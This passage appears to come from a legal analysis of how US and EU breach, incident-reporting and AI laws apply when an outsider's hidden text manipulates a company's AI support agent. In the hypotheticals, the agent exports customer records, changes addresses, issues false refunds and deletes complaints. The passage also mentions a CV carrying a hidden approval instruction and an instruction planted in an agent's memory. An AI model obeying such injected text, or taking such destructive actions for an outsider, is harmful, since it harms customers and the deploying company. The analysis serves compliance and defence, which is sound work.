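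The second trigger also has no threshold of harm. The Massachusetts Office of Consumer Affairs and Business Regulation describes it as an addition to the duty for breaches of security. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill S.100* would have limited it to uses that create "a substantial risk of identity theft or fraud", which suggests that its drafters thought no such limit applied, and the current statute does not contain one. A company could argue that a court should read the limit into the second trigger because the definition of a breach includes it, but the legislature wrote the two triggers as alternatives.

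Massachusetts protects only Social Security numbers, driver's licence or state identification numbers, and financial account or card numbers. A company must describe the nature of the incident in its notice to the attorney general and the director of consumer affairs, but must leave that description out of its notice to residents. A Massachusetts customer could therefore learn from the notice that someone had misused their information without learning that an AI agent was involved.

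### Health care providers and insurers

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health insurers, most health care providers and the businesses that handle patient data for them. It would cover an online pharmacy that billed insurers electronically, but not an ordinary retailer. Suppose the same outsider tricked the pharmacy's support agent into emailing patients' prescription records.

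HIPAA's breach rule defines a breach as an "acquisition, access, use, or disclosure" of protected health information that the privacy rules do not permit and that compromises the information's security or privacy. The pharmacy disclosed the records to a stranger, which those rules do not permit, so it does not matter whether the agent was authorised to access them.

The rule then presumes that an impermissible disclosure is a breach. To rebut the presumption, the pharmacy would have to show a low probability that the information had been compromised. It must consider at least the sensitivity of the information, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the pharmacy has reduced the risk. If a fraudster had received a prescription list by email, all four factors would count against the pharmacy. The Department of Health and Human Services' guidance, *Breach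 Notification Rule*, adds that an organisation may notify without doing the assessment.

HIPAA has three exceptions, and none would apply here. The first covers staff, and others acting under the organisation's authority, who unintentionally acquire, access or use information in good faith and within the scope of their authority. It does not apply if an impermissible disclosure follows, as one did here. The second covers an inadvertent disclosure between two authorised people at the same organisation, but the recipient here was an outsider. The third covers a recipient who could not reasonably have kept the information, but the outsider could keep the email.

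If the agent had used patients' records on the outsider's orders but sent nothing, the pharmacy could more plausibly argue that no breach had occurred. The use would still be impermissible, because carrying out an outsider's scheme is not a permitted reason for using patient data. The staff exception might apply if software could count as a "person acting under the authority" of the pharmacy, but that is doubtful for the same reasons as under state law. The pharmacy might have a better argument if it used its logs to show that nobody outside had received or viewed any of the data.

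In 2016 guidance on ransomware, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) took the position that attackers who encrypt patient data have acquired it, because they have taken possession or control of it. The same reasoning could be used against a health care provider whose AI agent is manipulated while it has patient records open, since whoever directs the agent also has a kind of control over those records. The comparison is imperfect, because ransomware attackers run their own program inside the victim's systems and lock the owner out. Still, the provider can't safely assume that data must leave its network before a breach occurs.

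HHS has also settled with organisations whose staff fell for phishing, the closest human equivalent of prompt injection. In the first of these settlements, announced in December 2023, Lafourche Medical Group, a Louisiana provider, paid $480,000 after an attacker got into an email account that held data on about 34,862 people. In April 2025 PIH Health, a California hospital network, agreed to pay $600,000 after a phishing attack compromised 45 employees' email accounts and exposed the data of 189,763 people. HHS also alleged that PIH had notified those affected too late.

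It did not help either organisation that an outsider had deceived its staff. The deception led to questions about the organisation's own preparations, and HHS said that Lafourche had never carried out the risk analysis that HIPAA requires. But the attackers themselves got into the email accounts, which is ordinary unauthorised access. The word "disclosure" in the rule is therefore better evidence than the settlements that a pharmacy would have a breach if its agent sent the information.

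### Health apps and the patient's authorisation

Many health apps fall outside HIPAA. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, applies its Health Breach Notification Rule to those that keep "personal health records". The rule defines a breach as the acquisition of identifiable health information "without the authorization of the individual".

Under state laws, a company can argue about what it allowed its agent to do. That argument fails under the health rule, because the company's permission does not replace that of the individual, meaning the user whom the information describes. The Federal Trade Commission accepted this point from the advocacy group Consumer Reports when it amended the rule in 2024. Consumer Reports had noted that Congress referred to the individual's authorisation, not that of the company holding the data.

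The FTC had already applied the rule to companies that shared data themselves. In February 2023 it brought its first case under the rule, against GoodRx, which offers prescription discounts. The FTC alleged that GoodRx had shared users' health information with advertising companies, including Facebook and Google, despite promising not to, and had never notified anyone. GoodRx agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In May 2023 Easy Healthcare agreed to pay a $100,000 penalty over Premom, its ovulation-tracking app, which had shared health information with outside companies, including Google.

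Nobody had broken into either app. If deliberately sending health data to an advertising partner is a breach, it would be hard to argue that a manipulated agent sending it to a criminal is not one. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's reading in either case. The 2024 amendment strengthened that reading by stating in the rule that a breach includes an unauthorised acquisition resulting from "a data breach or an unauthorized disclosure".

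Some of the roughly 120 organisations and individuals who commented opposed the amendment. Some business groups argued that the FTC was turning a duty to report breaches into a rule requiring consent for sharing data. Others warned that people would stop reading breach notices if companies had to send too many. Several asked for exceptions for inadvertent access or good-faith access by employees. The FTC refused, pointing out that Congress had written such exceptions into the law for HIPAA organisations but not into the provisions behind this rule. A health app therefore has no "employee or agent" exception to rely on.

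The FTC also presumes that unauthorised access led to acquisition unless the company has reliable evidence that it did not. In one of its examples, an employee opens someone's record by mistake and logs off without reading, using or disclosing anything. In another, the company recovers a lost laptop and forensic analysis shows that nobody opened the files. For a company whose agent was manipulated, the equivalent evidence would be a complete log of what the agent sent.

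According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Final Rule to Expand Scope of the Health Breach Notification*, the FTC also considers it a breach when a company obtains data for one legitimate purpose and later uses it for another that the individual did not authorise. This would help the rule cover an agent that used health data on an outsider's behalf without sending it outside the company. But the rule's definition refers to acquisition, so a company could dispute that such use is a breach more easily than it could dispute that a disclosure is one.

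The rule could apply even when an app shares data with its own agent provider. The FTC considers sharing with a service provider authorised if the provider performs a function that the app needs or the user requested, a contract forbids the provider from using the data for anything else, and the app's privacy notice clearly discloses the sharing. An app that lets its agent provider keep users' health data to improve the provider's own products may fail these conditions, and could then have a breach to report even if no outsider or prompt injection was involved.

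The FTC's rule would probably not cover an ordinary shop, although some commenters worried that its definitions would bring in sellers of tennis shoes, shampoo or vitamins. A personal health record must be able to draw information from multiple sources and be "managed, shared, and controlled by or primarily for the individual". A shop keeps its record of past orders mainly for its own business, so the record does not fit that description well.

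### Lenders, brokers and other financial firms

The FTC's Safeguards Rule covers financial institutions other than banks, such as mortgage brokers and many car dealers. The Federal Trade Commission's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2023) has required these institutions since 13 May 2024 to report to the FTC when someone acquires the unencrypted information of at least 500 consumers without authorisation. The deadline is 30 days after discovery, and the FTC intends to make the reports public, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2023).

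As in the health rule, the authorisation that counts is from the person the information is about. *Safeguards Snafu?*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, called this a surprise. The FTC had proposed using the rule's existing term "security event", which covers unauthorised access to an information system or misuse of one. A manipulated agent would arguably have met that definition too, but a company could have disputed that the access was unauthorised. The final wording leaves little room for that dispute. Another law firm, Perkins Coie, points out that it even covers a company that deliberately shares customer information without the customer's authorisation.

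The rule has no threshold of harm. In a passage quoted by the law firm Severson & Werson, the FTC explains that the duty arises when someone has acquired the information, "rather than when misuse is considered likely". The FTC also presumes that unauthorised access led to acquisition unless the institution can show otherwise.

A retailer that issues its own credit card to consumers counts as a financial institution under the Safeguards Rule. If the retailer did this, and the export included the records of at least 500 cardholders, it would probably have to report the export to the FTC. The rule protects customer information generally, not just listed types such as Social Security numbers, so it could cover cardholders whom the state laws leave out. But it requires a report only to the FTC, so the retailer would not necessarily notify those cardholders.

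Brokers, investment advisers and investment funds have different obligations under Regulation S-P, a privacy rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) amended in 2024. Larger firms have had to comply with the amendments since 3 December 2025. A firm must notify people within 30 days of becoming aware of an incident if someone has, or is reasonably likely to have, "accessed or used" their sensitive customer information without authorisation. It does not have to notify them if it finds, after a reasonable investigation, that the information is unlikely to be used in a way that causes substantial harm or inconvenience.

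The word "used" matters for agents that can act on accounts. An outsider might get a broker's agent to change the bank account that receives a customer's withdrawals. The agent would use the customer's account number and identity details to do this, but never send them to the outsider. The better reading is that using the details for an outsider's fraud is unauthorised, although the SEC's wording does not settle whose authorisation counts. A firm might reply that it had authorised its agent to use those details, but if valid access carried authority for every later use, the word "used" would add little.

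Regulation S-P applies to many of the firms for which FINRA wrote its primer. The primer states that prompt injection requires no unauthorised access, so a broker relying on it could overlook a duty under the regulation that is triggered by unauthorised use.

### The US triggers side by side

The table covers two cases in which each law applies to the company and protects the information the agent handled. In one, the agent emailed the information to an outsider. In the other, it used the information for the outsider's purposes without sending it out.

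| Law | Trigger | Agent sent the information out | Agent only used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Acquisition by an unauthorised person | Plainly met | Not met |
| New York | Access or acquisition by a person without valid authorisation | Plainly met | Arguably met |
| Ohio | Access and acquisition, with a material risk of fraud | Plainly met if the recipient is likely to commit fraud | Not met |
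| Massachusetts | Acquisition or use by an unauthorised person, or use for an unauthorised purpose | Plainly met | Plainly met |
| HIPAA | Acquisition, access, use or disclosure that the privacy rules do not permit | Plainly met | Arguably met; the company may be able to show a low probability of compromise |
| Health Breach Notification Rule | Acquisition without the individual's authorisation | Plainly met | Arguably met |
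| Safeguards Rule | Acquisition without the customer's authorisation, for at least 500 consumers | Plainly met | Arguably met, if directing the agent counts as access |
| Regulation S-P | Access or use without authorisation | Plainly met, unless substantial harm is unlikely | Arguably met, with the same exception |

Gold argues that state breach laws fit "AI-native" incidents badly because they depend on someone acquiring listed information. In his example, an attacker corrupts a credit-scoring model so that it misjudges a demographic group, which harms people without anyone acquiring a record. Lawyers who expect breach laws to fail for AI incidents are often thinking of this kind of attack. The laws do have that gap, but an agent that emails out Social Security numbers does not fall into it. For such an agent, the limits on which data the laws protect matter more than the wording of the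 trigger, as the 780 customers without a right to notice illustrate.

As of early December 2026, no US regulator or state attorney general appears to have said publicly how any of these laws applies to a manipulated agent. FINRA's primer explains the attack but does not interpret any breach law. The June 2026 executive order on AI-enabled intrusions concerns criminal enforcement. Meta's notices to the attorneys general of Maine and Nebraska concerned account takeovers, so the question did not arise.

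## Testing for a reportable incident when no personal data is taken

US breach laws barely apply to the retailer's changed addresses, false refunds and deleted complaints because the outsider took no personal data through them. The GDPR applies to them only where the agent altered or destroyed data about people. Other laws cover security incidents, meaning events that harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems, whether or not personal data is involved. Most of these laws apply based on an event's effects, regardless of who had permission to cause it. A company will usually find it easy to tell that its manipulated agent caused an incident, but harder to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report.

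### Six sets of incident rules

NIS2 is a 2022 EU directive on the security of important services such as energy, hospitals and cloud computing. DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025.

Gold points out that the United States has no single federal framework for AI security incidents. The rules depend on a company's industry and on whether its shares are listed. Listed companies must report material incidents to investors under Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular reports. New York's Department of Financial Services has a cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, for the banks, insurers and lenders it licenses. A 2021 rule from three federal banking regulators gives banks 36 hours to report their most serious incidents. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical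 Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will add a reporting duty for critical infrastructure once its final rule takes effect.

| Rules | What counts as an incident | What makes it reportable | Does it depend on unauthorised access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | An event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services | Severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others, whether actual or possible | No |
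| DORA | An unplanned event that compromises the security of systems and harms data or services | An effect on critical services, plus either malicious unauthorised access that may cause data losses or two other thresholds | No, but such access makes a report much more likely |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | An "unauthorized occurrence" that jeopardises a company's systems or the information in them | Materiality to investors | No; the occurrence must be unauthorised, but an accident generally is |
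| Part 500 | An act or attempt to gain unauthorised access to, disrupt or misuse a system or its information | A duty to notify another authority, likely material harm to normal operations, or ransomware in a material part of the systems | No; misuse or disruption is enough |
| 36-hour rule | An occurrence that actually harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information | Actual or likely material disruption of banking services, a major business line or financial stability | No |
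| CIRCIA, as proposed | An event that actually jeopardises systems or information "without lawful authority" | One of four serious impacts | Only for one of the four impacts |

### NIS2 and online marketplaces

NIS2's definition of an incident covers events that compromise the availability of data, and it does not use the words "unauthorised" or "access". An agent that deletes files therefore causes an incident whether it was following a stranger's orders or somebody had configured it badly.

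The directive's threshold is vague because it depends on words like "severe" and "considerable". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) specifies when an incident is significant enough to report for some digital businesses, including cloud providers, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks. Reportable incidents include those that caused, or were capable of causing, a death, considerable damage to someone's health, the theft of the business's trade secrets, or a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower.

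Another criterion does depend on access, and covers "successful, suspectedly malicious and unauthorised access" that could cause severe operational disruption. The outsider who manipulates an agent is the malicious party and has unauthorised access, even if the business argues that its agent's own access was authorised. The Commission's example is an attacker who settles into a network to disrupt services later. An instruction that an outsider plants in an agent's memory, to take effect when a certain request arrives, is quite similar. Whether the business would have to report it depends on what the agent could do when the instruction took effect, since an agent that can only look up opening hours could not cause severe disruption.

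For online marketplaces, a suspicion of malice also changes how many users an incident must affect to be significant. If a suspectedly malicious action compromises the integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of data related to providing the marketplace, the incident is significant however few users it affects. Without such a suspicion, it must affect more than 5% of the marketplace's EU users or more than one million of them, whichever is smaller. A marketplace with 100,000 EU users would have to report 40 changed addresses if an outsider had manipulated its agent. If the agent had malfunctioned instead, this criterion would apply only if more than 5,000 users were affected. Whether the marketplace has to report could therefore depend on the original email, which shows whether there was an outsider.

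The regulation also treats small incidents as one if at least two happen within six months, they have the same apparent root cause and their combined losses exceed the financial threshold. A marketplace that keeps refunding the victims of similar injections therefore has to assess those incidents together.

### What the SEC means by "unauthorized"

Item 1.05 may cover harm caused by a manipulated agent, even though its definition of a cybersecurity incident requires an "unauthorized occurrence". When the SEC (2023) adopted the rule, it explained that an accidental occurrence is generally an unauthorised one, even if there is no confirmed malicious activity. Its example is a company that accidentally exposes customer data.

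An employee who exposes a database by mistake usually has permission to manage it. If the exposure is still unauthorised, a valid account is not enough to make an occurrence authorised. So the retailer could hardly argue that changes that an outsider obtained by deception were authorised just because its agent's account allowed them.

The definition also covers occurrences "conducted through" a company's systems, which fits the case of an outsider directing an agent by email. Those systems include ones the company uses but does not own. The SEC refused to exclude them because a company could then evade the rule by outsourcing all its information technology. An incident can therefore be reportable even if the agent runs on its provider's servers.

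Theft of money may not meet the definition, because the occurrence must jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or information, and a payment to a thief does not necessarily do that. In August 2024 Orion, a chemical company listed in New York, told investors that an employee had been tricked into wiring about $60 million to fraudsters. It did not believe that anyone had gained unauthorised access to its data or systems. A company in that position can dispute that it had a cybersecurity incident, even though investors would clearly want to know about the loss. An agent's false refund meets the definition more clearly if it leaves a false entry in the order records, because that impairs the integrity of information.

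The company must report the incident if it is material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important when making an investment decision. The SEC expects companies to consider the money lost, harm to their reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, and the prospect of lawsuits or investigations. They must also consider related occurrences together, so a company cannot avoid disclosure by assessing 150 refunds one at a time.

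Foreign companies with US-listed shares have a similar duty under Form 6-K, according to SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). LexBlog reports that trade associations want the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, partly because they think it leads to premature disclosure. Failing that, they want the SEC to use the federal banking regulators' definition of an incident. As of early December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have proposed either change. The banking definition would require actual harm, but it would also drop the word "unauthorized", which would remove any argument about the agent's permissions.

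### CIRCIA's unfinished rule

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its proposed rules, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, in April 2024. Covington's *CISA Proposes Rules for Critical Infrastructure Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) quotes their definition of a cyber incident as an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority" a system or the information on it.

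In that phrase, "authority" means permission to put the system or information in jeopardy, not permission to log in. The retailer let its agent delete complaints but never let anyone use the agent to destroy them for a stranger's benefit. One of the proposal's exceptions supports this reading. According to a summary by CISA (2024), it excludes incidents that someone, such as a hired security tester, causes in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner or operator. An incident caused at an outsider's request would not qualify for this exception.

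Only "substantial" incidents would be reportable. An incident would qualify if it caused a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, seriously affected the safety and resilience of operations, or disrupted the organisation's ability to do business or deliver goods and services. Unauthorised access would also qualify if it came through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider. An attacker who corrupted an agent provider's product and so reached its customers' systems might meet the supplier test, but an email to one deployer's agent would not, because it compromises no supplier.

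CISA lists "intentional exfiltration of sensitive data in an unauthorized manner for an unauthorized purpose" among its examples of substantial incidents. Emailing a power company's network plans to an outsider, as a manipulated agent might, would fit that description even if the plans contained no personal data. A minor disruption, such as a brief outage of a business system, would probably not qualify.

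None of this is binding yet. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and that the review was still pending on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, though others may do so voluntarily. Many commenters on the proposal wanted a narrower scope, so the final thresholds may differ.

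Mascellino reports that CISA's new voluntary form distinguishes between malware, hacking, social engineering and insider threats. A company whose agent was manipulated would probably have to choose social engineering, even though that term refers to tricking people and the outsider tricked a program.

### Employees who paid on spoofed emails

Companies have long lost money this way when fraudsters deceived their staff. In October 2018 the SEC reported on nine listed companies whose employees had sent money to fraudsters because of emails that appeared to come from the company's executives or suppliers. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues Report on Cyber Fraud Against Public Companies, Internal Control Requirements*, each company lost at least $1 million and two lost more than $30 million. Together they lost nearly $100 million and recovered almost none of it. The largest loss was over $45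 million, according to *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies* by Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues. That company made 14 payments over several weeks before a foreign bank raised the alarm.

The SEC was investigating whether the companies had adequate internal accounting controls. Shearman's *SEC says Cyber Breach may be Violation of Internal Controls* (2018) explains that US law requires listed companies to have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions and access to company assets occur only with management's general or specific authorisation. The SEC brought no charges, but it warned other companies to consider these frauds when designing their controls.

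An employee may be able to make a payment that management has not authorised. The retailer's management had authorised its agent to refund customers who were owed money, so the 150 refunds were unauthorised even though the agent's account could issue them. If the retailer is subject to this law, it has to consider whether its controls were adequate, separately from any duty to notify. Losing money does not prove that a company broke the law. In 2024 a federal judge in New York held, in the SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds, that the provision concerns financial accounting and not cybersecurity controls in general. It could therefore cover the refunds, but probably not the deleted complaints.

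Some of the nine companies had suitable controls that their staff misunderstood or ignored. One accounting employee misread the company's approval rules and thought he had authority that belonged to the chief financial officer. An agent could misread a written rule too, or an outsider could persuade it that an exception applied. *When AI Is Hijacked* (2026), an article by the German law firm Heuking, warns that injected text may lead an agent to bypass internal approvals, and suggests that a person confirm payments before they go out. This works best if the payment system enforces the confirmation, but it adds little protection if the person approves 150 refunds without checking them.

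### Whether insurers treat a deceived payment as computer fraud

Many companies have crime insurance that covers "computer fraud". When an email tricks an employee into paying a fraudster, the insurer may refuse to cover the loss, arguing that nobody hacked anything and the employee was allowed to make the payment. Some US federal appeals court rulings have favored the insurer and others the policyholder. These rulings interpret insurance contracts and create no duty to notify a regulator, but they address the same problem as a manipulated AI agent that makes a payment, because in both cases the payer was deceived but had valid access.

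In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), Medidata's finance staff wired nearly $4.8 million after receiving emails that seemed to come from the company's president. The fraudsters had used code that made the company's email system display the president's name and picture. The Second Circuit held that this was a fraudulent entry of data into the company's computer system, which Medidata's insurance policy covered. The court did not think the several steps employees took to make the payment broke the link between the fake emails and the loss.

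A week later, the Sixth Circuit decided *American Tooling Center v. Travelers*. A manufacturer had sent about $834,000 to someone posing as its Chinese supplier. The manufacturer's insurance policy covered the use of a computer to "fraudulently cause a transfer" of money. The insurer argued that this wording meant hacking, but the court replied that the policy did not say so and that the insurer could have written a narrower definition.

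Two earlier rulings reached the opposite conclusion. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), a caller posing as a supplier asked an oil company to change the supplier's bank details, then followed up with an email and a letter on the supplier's letterhead. An employee phoned the number on the letter to check. The company approved the change and paid the fraudsters about $7 million, some of which it recovered. The Fifth Circuit thought the email was only incidental to payments the company itself had authorised.

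In *Pestmaster v. Travelers* (2016), a pest control company let a payroll contractor take money from its bank account to pay its payroll taxes, and the contractor kept some of the money. The Ninth Circuit held that "fraudulently cause a transfer" in the company's insurance policy means to cause an unauthorised transfer. It reasoned that computers are involved in almost every business transaction, so a broader reading would turn the policy into insurance against fraud in general.

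The disagreement is less direct than it looks, because the courts applied different states' laws and the *Medidata* policy had different wording. *American Tooling* is the only one of the four decisions that its court published as binding precedent.

Under the reasoning of *Medidata* and *American Tooling*, insurance should cover a loss more readily when an agent makes the payment than when a deceived employee does. The outsider's text enters the company's system as data and leads a program to send money, without any employee deciding to pay. *Apache* would help an insurer less than it first appears, because the email alone caused the payment in the retailer's case. The *Apache* court could treat the email as a minor part of the fraud by emphasising the phone calls, the employee's check on the request and the company's decision to pay.

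*Pestmaster* is the insurer's better precedent. The insurer would argue that the retailer authorised its agent to issue refunds, just as Pestmaster authorised its contractor to withdraw money. The retailer could answer that Pestmaster agreed to each transfer and was cheated over what happened to the money afterwards, whereas the retailer never agreed to refund a stranger. This answer seems right, but it depends on judging authorisation for each payment rather than from the account's general permissions.

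An insurer could also cite *Universal American v. National Union* (2015), from New York's highest court. A health insurer had paid more than $18 million after health care providers entered claims in its system for services that nobody had performed. The court held that a policy covering fraudulent entry of data protected against dishonest access to the system, not false content from people with permission to use it. Anyone may email the retailer's support address, so its insurer could call the hidden instructions false content from a permitted user. But a court might well consider the injection an attack on the system, because it takes control of what the agent does next, while a false claim only gives the system false information.

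An exclusion's exact wording may matter more than any of these arguments. In *Aqua Star v. Travelers* (2018), the Ninth Circuit rejected a seafood importer's claim because an employee had entered the fraudster's bank details, and the policy excluded losses from data entered by "a natural person" with authority to use the system. That exclusion might not apply if an AI agent had entered the details. But insurers can rewrite such clauses, and many now sell separate cover for losses caused by deceived employees, so a company should check whether its policy covers a manipulated AI agent.

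### The retailer's refunds, addresses and complaints

The retailer may have no incident to report to a cybersecurity authority in the EU. NIS2 covers online marketplaces, where other traders or consumers sell, but not shops that sell only their own goods. DORA, Part 500 and the 36-hour rule apply to financial firms. If the retailer is outside all of these rules, it has a security incident in the ordinary sense, but they don't require it to report these three harms.

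The answer is different if the company also lets other traders sell on its site and the support agent serves their customers. The 40 changed addresses would then probably be enough to make the incident reportable, because they are data related to providing the marketplace, somebody has compromised their integrity, and the hidden text gives reason to suspect malice.

The refunds alone are a harder case. The €60,000 loss is well below the €500,000 threshold, and it would exceed 5% of turnover only if the retailer's turnover were below €1.2 million. However, the European Commission also counts the costs of investigation, legal advice, communication and compensating customers, though not fines or later security improvements. An incident also qualifies if it could have caused a loss above the threshold. At €400 each, the 1,251st refund would have taken the loss past €500,000, so the retailer would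 need to explain what would have stopped the agent before then. A daily limit that the agent could not change would be a good answer, and a stronger one than a monitoring team that happened to notice the pattern after 150 refunds.

The retailer would have only a weak argument that the marketplace rule on malicious actions does not cover the 300 deleted complaints. The rule mentions integrity, confidentiality and authenticity but not availability. However, integrity ordinarily includes completeness, and a file missing 300 complaints is incomplete. If several of the complaints had reported that a heater caught fire, losing those warnings could also be capable of causing considerable damage to someone's health, which is a separate reason to report.

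Stopping the agent could itself create a reportable incident. A marketplace must report if limited availability affects more than 5% of its EU users, or more than one million of them. According to the European Commission, availability is limited when some functions of a service, such as chat, do not work. A marketplace that handled all customer support through its agent might therefore have to report after switching the agent off to contain the attack. The exemption for scheduled maintenance would not help, because the shutdown would be unplanned.

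If the retailer, as a listed company, is subject to Item 1.05, it must disclose material cybersecurity incidents to investors. All three harms probably come from a cybersecurity incident, since the agent falsified or deleted information in the retailer's systems. But a loss of €60,000, 40 misdirected deliveries and 300 missing complaints are unlikely to be material to a sizeable company. The retailer has to assess them together with the exported customer records, which could lead to lawsuits and a regulator's investigation. Even then, the incident may not be material. The three harms also look too minor to count as a substantial cyber incident under CIRCIA's proposed rule, even if the final rule covers large retailers.

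### If the deployer is a bank

Suppose instead the deployer is a Spanish bank with a branch licensed in New York. Its support agent reads the same hidden text, changes 40 customers' contact addresses, makes 150 payments of €400 to accounts the outsider controls, and deletes 300 complaints. The losses are no larger than the retailer's, but the bank has more regulators.

In the EU, the bank would report under DORA instead of NIS2. EU law defines the security of systems as their ability to resist events that may compromise data or services, and an agent that carries out a stranger's orders has not resisted such an event. This undercuts any argument by the bank that its systems' security was not compromised because the agent worked as built. That argument would not help with the 150 payments either, because DORA also covers incidents that affect payment services or payment data, whether or not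 they are related to information technology.

The bank must report only "major" incidents. Under a 2024 DORA regulation, a major incident must affect critical services, which include financial services that need a licence, such as payments. An incident that does so is major if it involves successful, malicious and unauthorised access that may result in data losses. The outsider acted maliciously and the complaints are gone, so the only doubt is whether the outsider's use of the agent counts as "access". If the bank accepts that it does, it must report the incident even if it meets no financial threshold.

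If it does not accept this, it must check whether the incident meets at least two other thresholds:

- The incident costs the bank more than €100,000. The payments account for €60,000, and investigation costs also count.
- The damage to critical data affects the bank's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements. EU payments law sets deadlines for answering customers' complaints, and the bank cannot answer complaints it no longer has.
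- The incident affects two or more EU countries.
- It lasts longer than 24 hours, or a service supporting a critical function is down for more than two hours.

Other thresholds cover the number of customers and transactions affected and damage to the bank's reputation. The bank could easily meet two of them, so arguing about "access" may not help it.

The US 36-hour rule leads to a different result. Its definition of a computer-security incident does not mention authorisation, and the false addresses and missing complaints are actual harm to information. The regulators had proposed to include violations of a bank's security policies, but dropped them from the final rule. The bank must notify its regulator only if the incident has materially disrupted its operations or is reasonably likely to. Forty wrong addresses and 150 small payments would not disrupt a bank. Switching off the agent might,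 if the branch's customers could not get help or make payments without it. The regulators' own examples of reportable incidents include a failed system upgrade that causes widespread outages, so the bank would not need to find an intruder for the incident to be reportable.

US banks must also report suspected crimes. If the bank believes it was the victim of crimes involving at least $25,000 at its New York branch, it must file a suspicious activity report, even if it cannot identify a suspect. This duty depends on the suspected crime and the amount, not on how the thief got the money. It covers the stolen payments better than the cybersecurity rules do. However, the reports are confidential, so customers and investors would not learn about the incident from them.

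Part 500 has the most suitable wording because it covers any act or attempt, successful or not, to "misuse" an information system or the information stored on it. The bank would have a cybersecurity event as soon as the hidden text arrived, even if a filter stopped the agent from acting on it. The definition still applies if the agent used valid credentials, because someone can misuse a system without breaking into it.

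Most such events are not reportable to New York's regulator. The bank must report an event that is reasonably likely to materially harm a material part of the bank's normal operations, or one that affects the bank and that it must report to another government or supervisory body. The three harms would probably not meet the first test, but the second has no minimum loss. Read literally, the second test would require a report in New York if the bank had to send a DORA report to Spain's banking supervisor, although New York's regulator may not have had foreign supervisors in mind. It is less clear whether a confidential report of a suspected crime would have the same effect.

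## Checking duties that apply to AI systems and software products

If the retailer sells only its own goods, EU cybersecurity rules probably don't require it to report the refunds, the changed addresses or the deleted complaints. Those rules, like the breach laws, apply mainly to the organisation whose data or systems are harmed. Other laws apply to the companies that make AI models, AI systems or software, so the retailer's agent provider or the maker of the underlying model could have to report an incident that the retailer need not.

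| Duty | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline for the first report | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or an infringement affecting people in several countries | Probably from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
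| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | From January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and hardware products | Actively exploited vulnerabilities; severe incidents | 24 hours | Since September 2026 |

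### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, treats an incident or malfunction involving an AI system as serious if it causes, even indirectly, one of four kinds of harm. These are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not mention access or authorisation, so it makes no difference that the retailer's agent had a valid account.

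But Article 73 requires reports only about high-risk systems. These are mainly AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Answering emails about parcels is not a listed use, so the provider of the retailer's agent has nothing to report under Article 73, however much damage the agent did.

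A recruiter's agent would be high-risk. In the NCSC's example, a candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it for interview. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction, which fits this case. The draft also limits the duty to harm that arises from a system's intended purpose or "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and excludes harm from unexpected use by the system's users. A provider would find it hard to argue that hidden commands are unexpected, because the first attacks were published four years ago.

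The provider's better argument is that one undeserved interview is not a serious harm. Under the draft, an infringement of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes with them significantly and on a large scale. One of the draft's examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. If the hidden text had made the agent reject every later applicant with a foreign-sounding name, the incident might well qualify.

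A leak of personal data could also count as an infringement of fundamental rights, since data protection is a right in the EU's Charter. Under the draft's reading, though, a leak of 1,800 records would probably be too small to count. The leak would also have to involve the infringement of an obligation, and under the Court of Justice's ruling in the Bulgarian case, a well-protected company could lose many records to an injection without infringing any. Stolen money fits the definition poorly too, because harm to property under the draft depends largely on whether the property still works.

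A manipulated agent could more easily cause a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The draft treats a disruption as irreversible if it destroys essential records, such as patient data or financial transactions, that nobody can reliably restore. However, for many high-risk systems already subject to equivalent reporting duties, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental rights infringements. According to the draft, this applies to systems in sectors such as water and electricity because of NIS2, and to some financial systems because of DORA. Gold writes that the AI Act's reporting duty is aimed at safety harms rather than security breaches, and the draft largely supports this.

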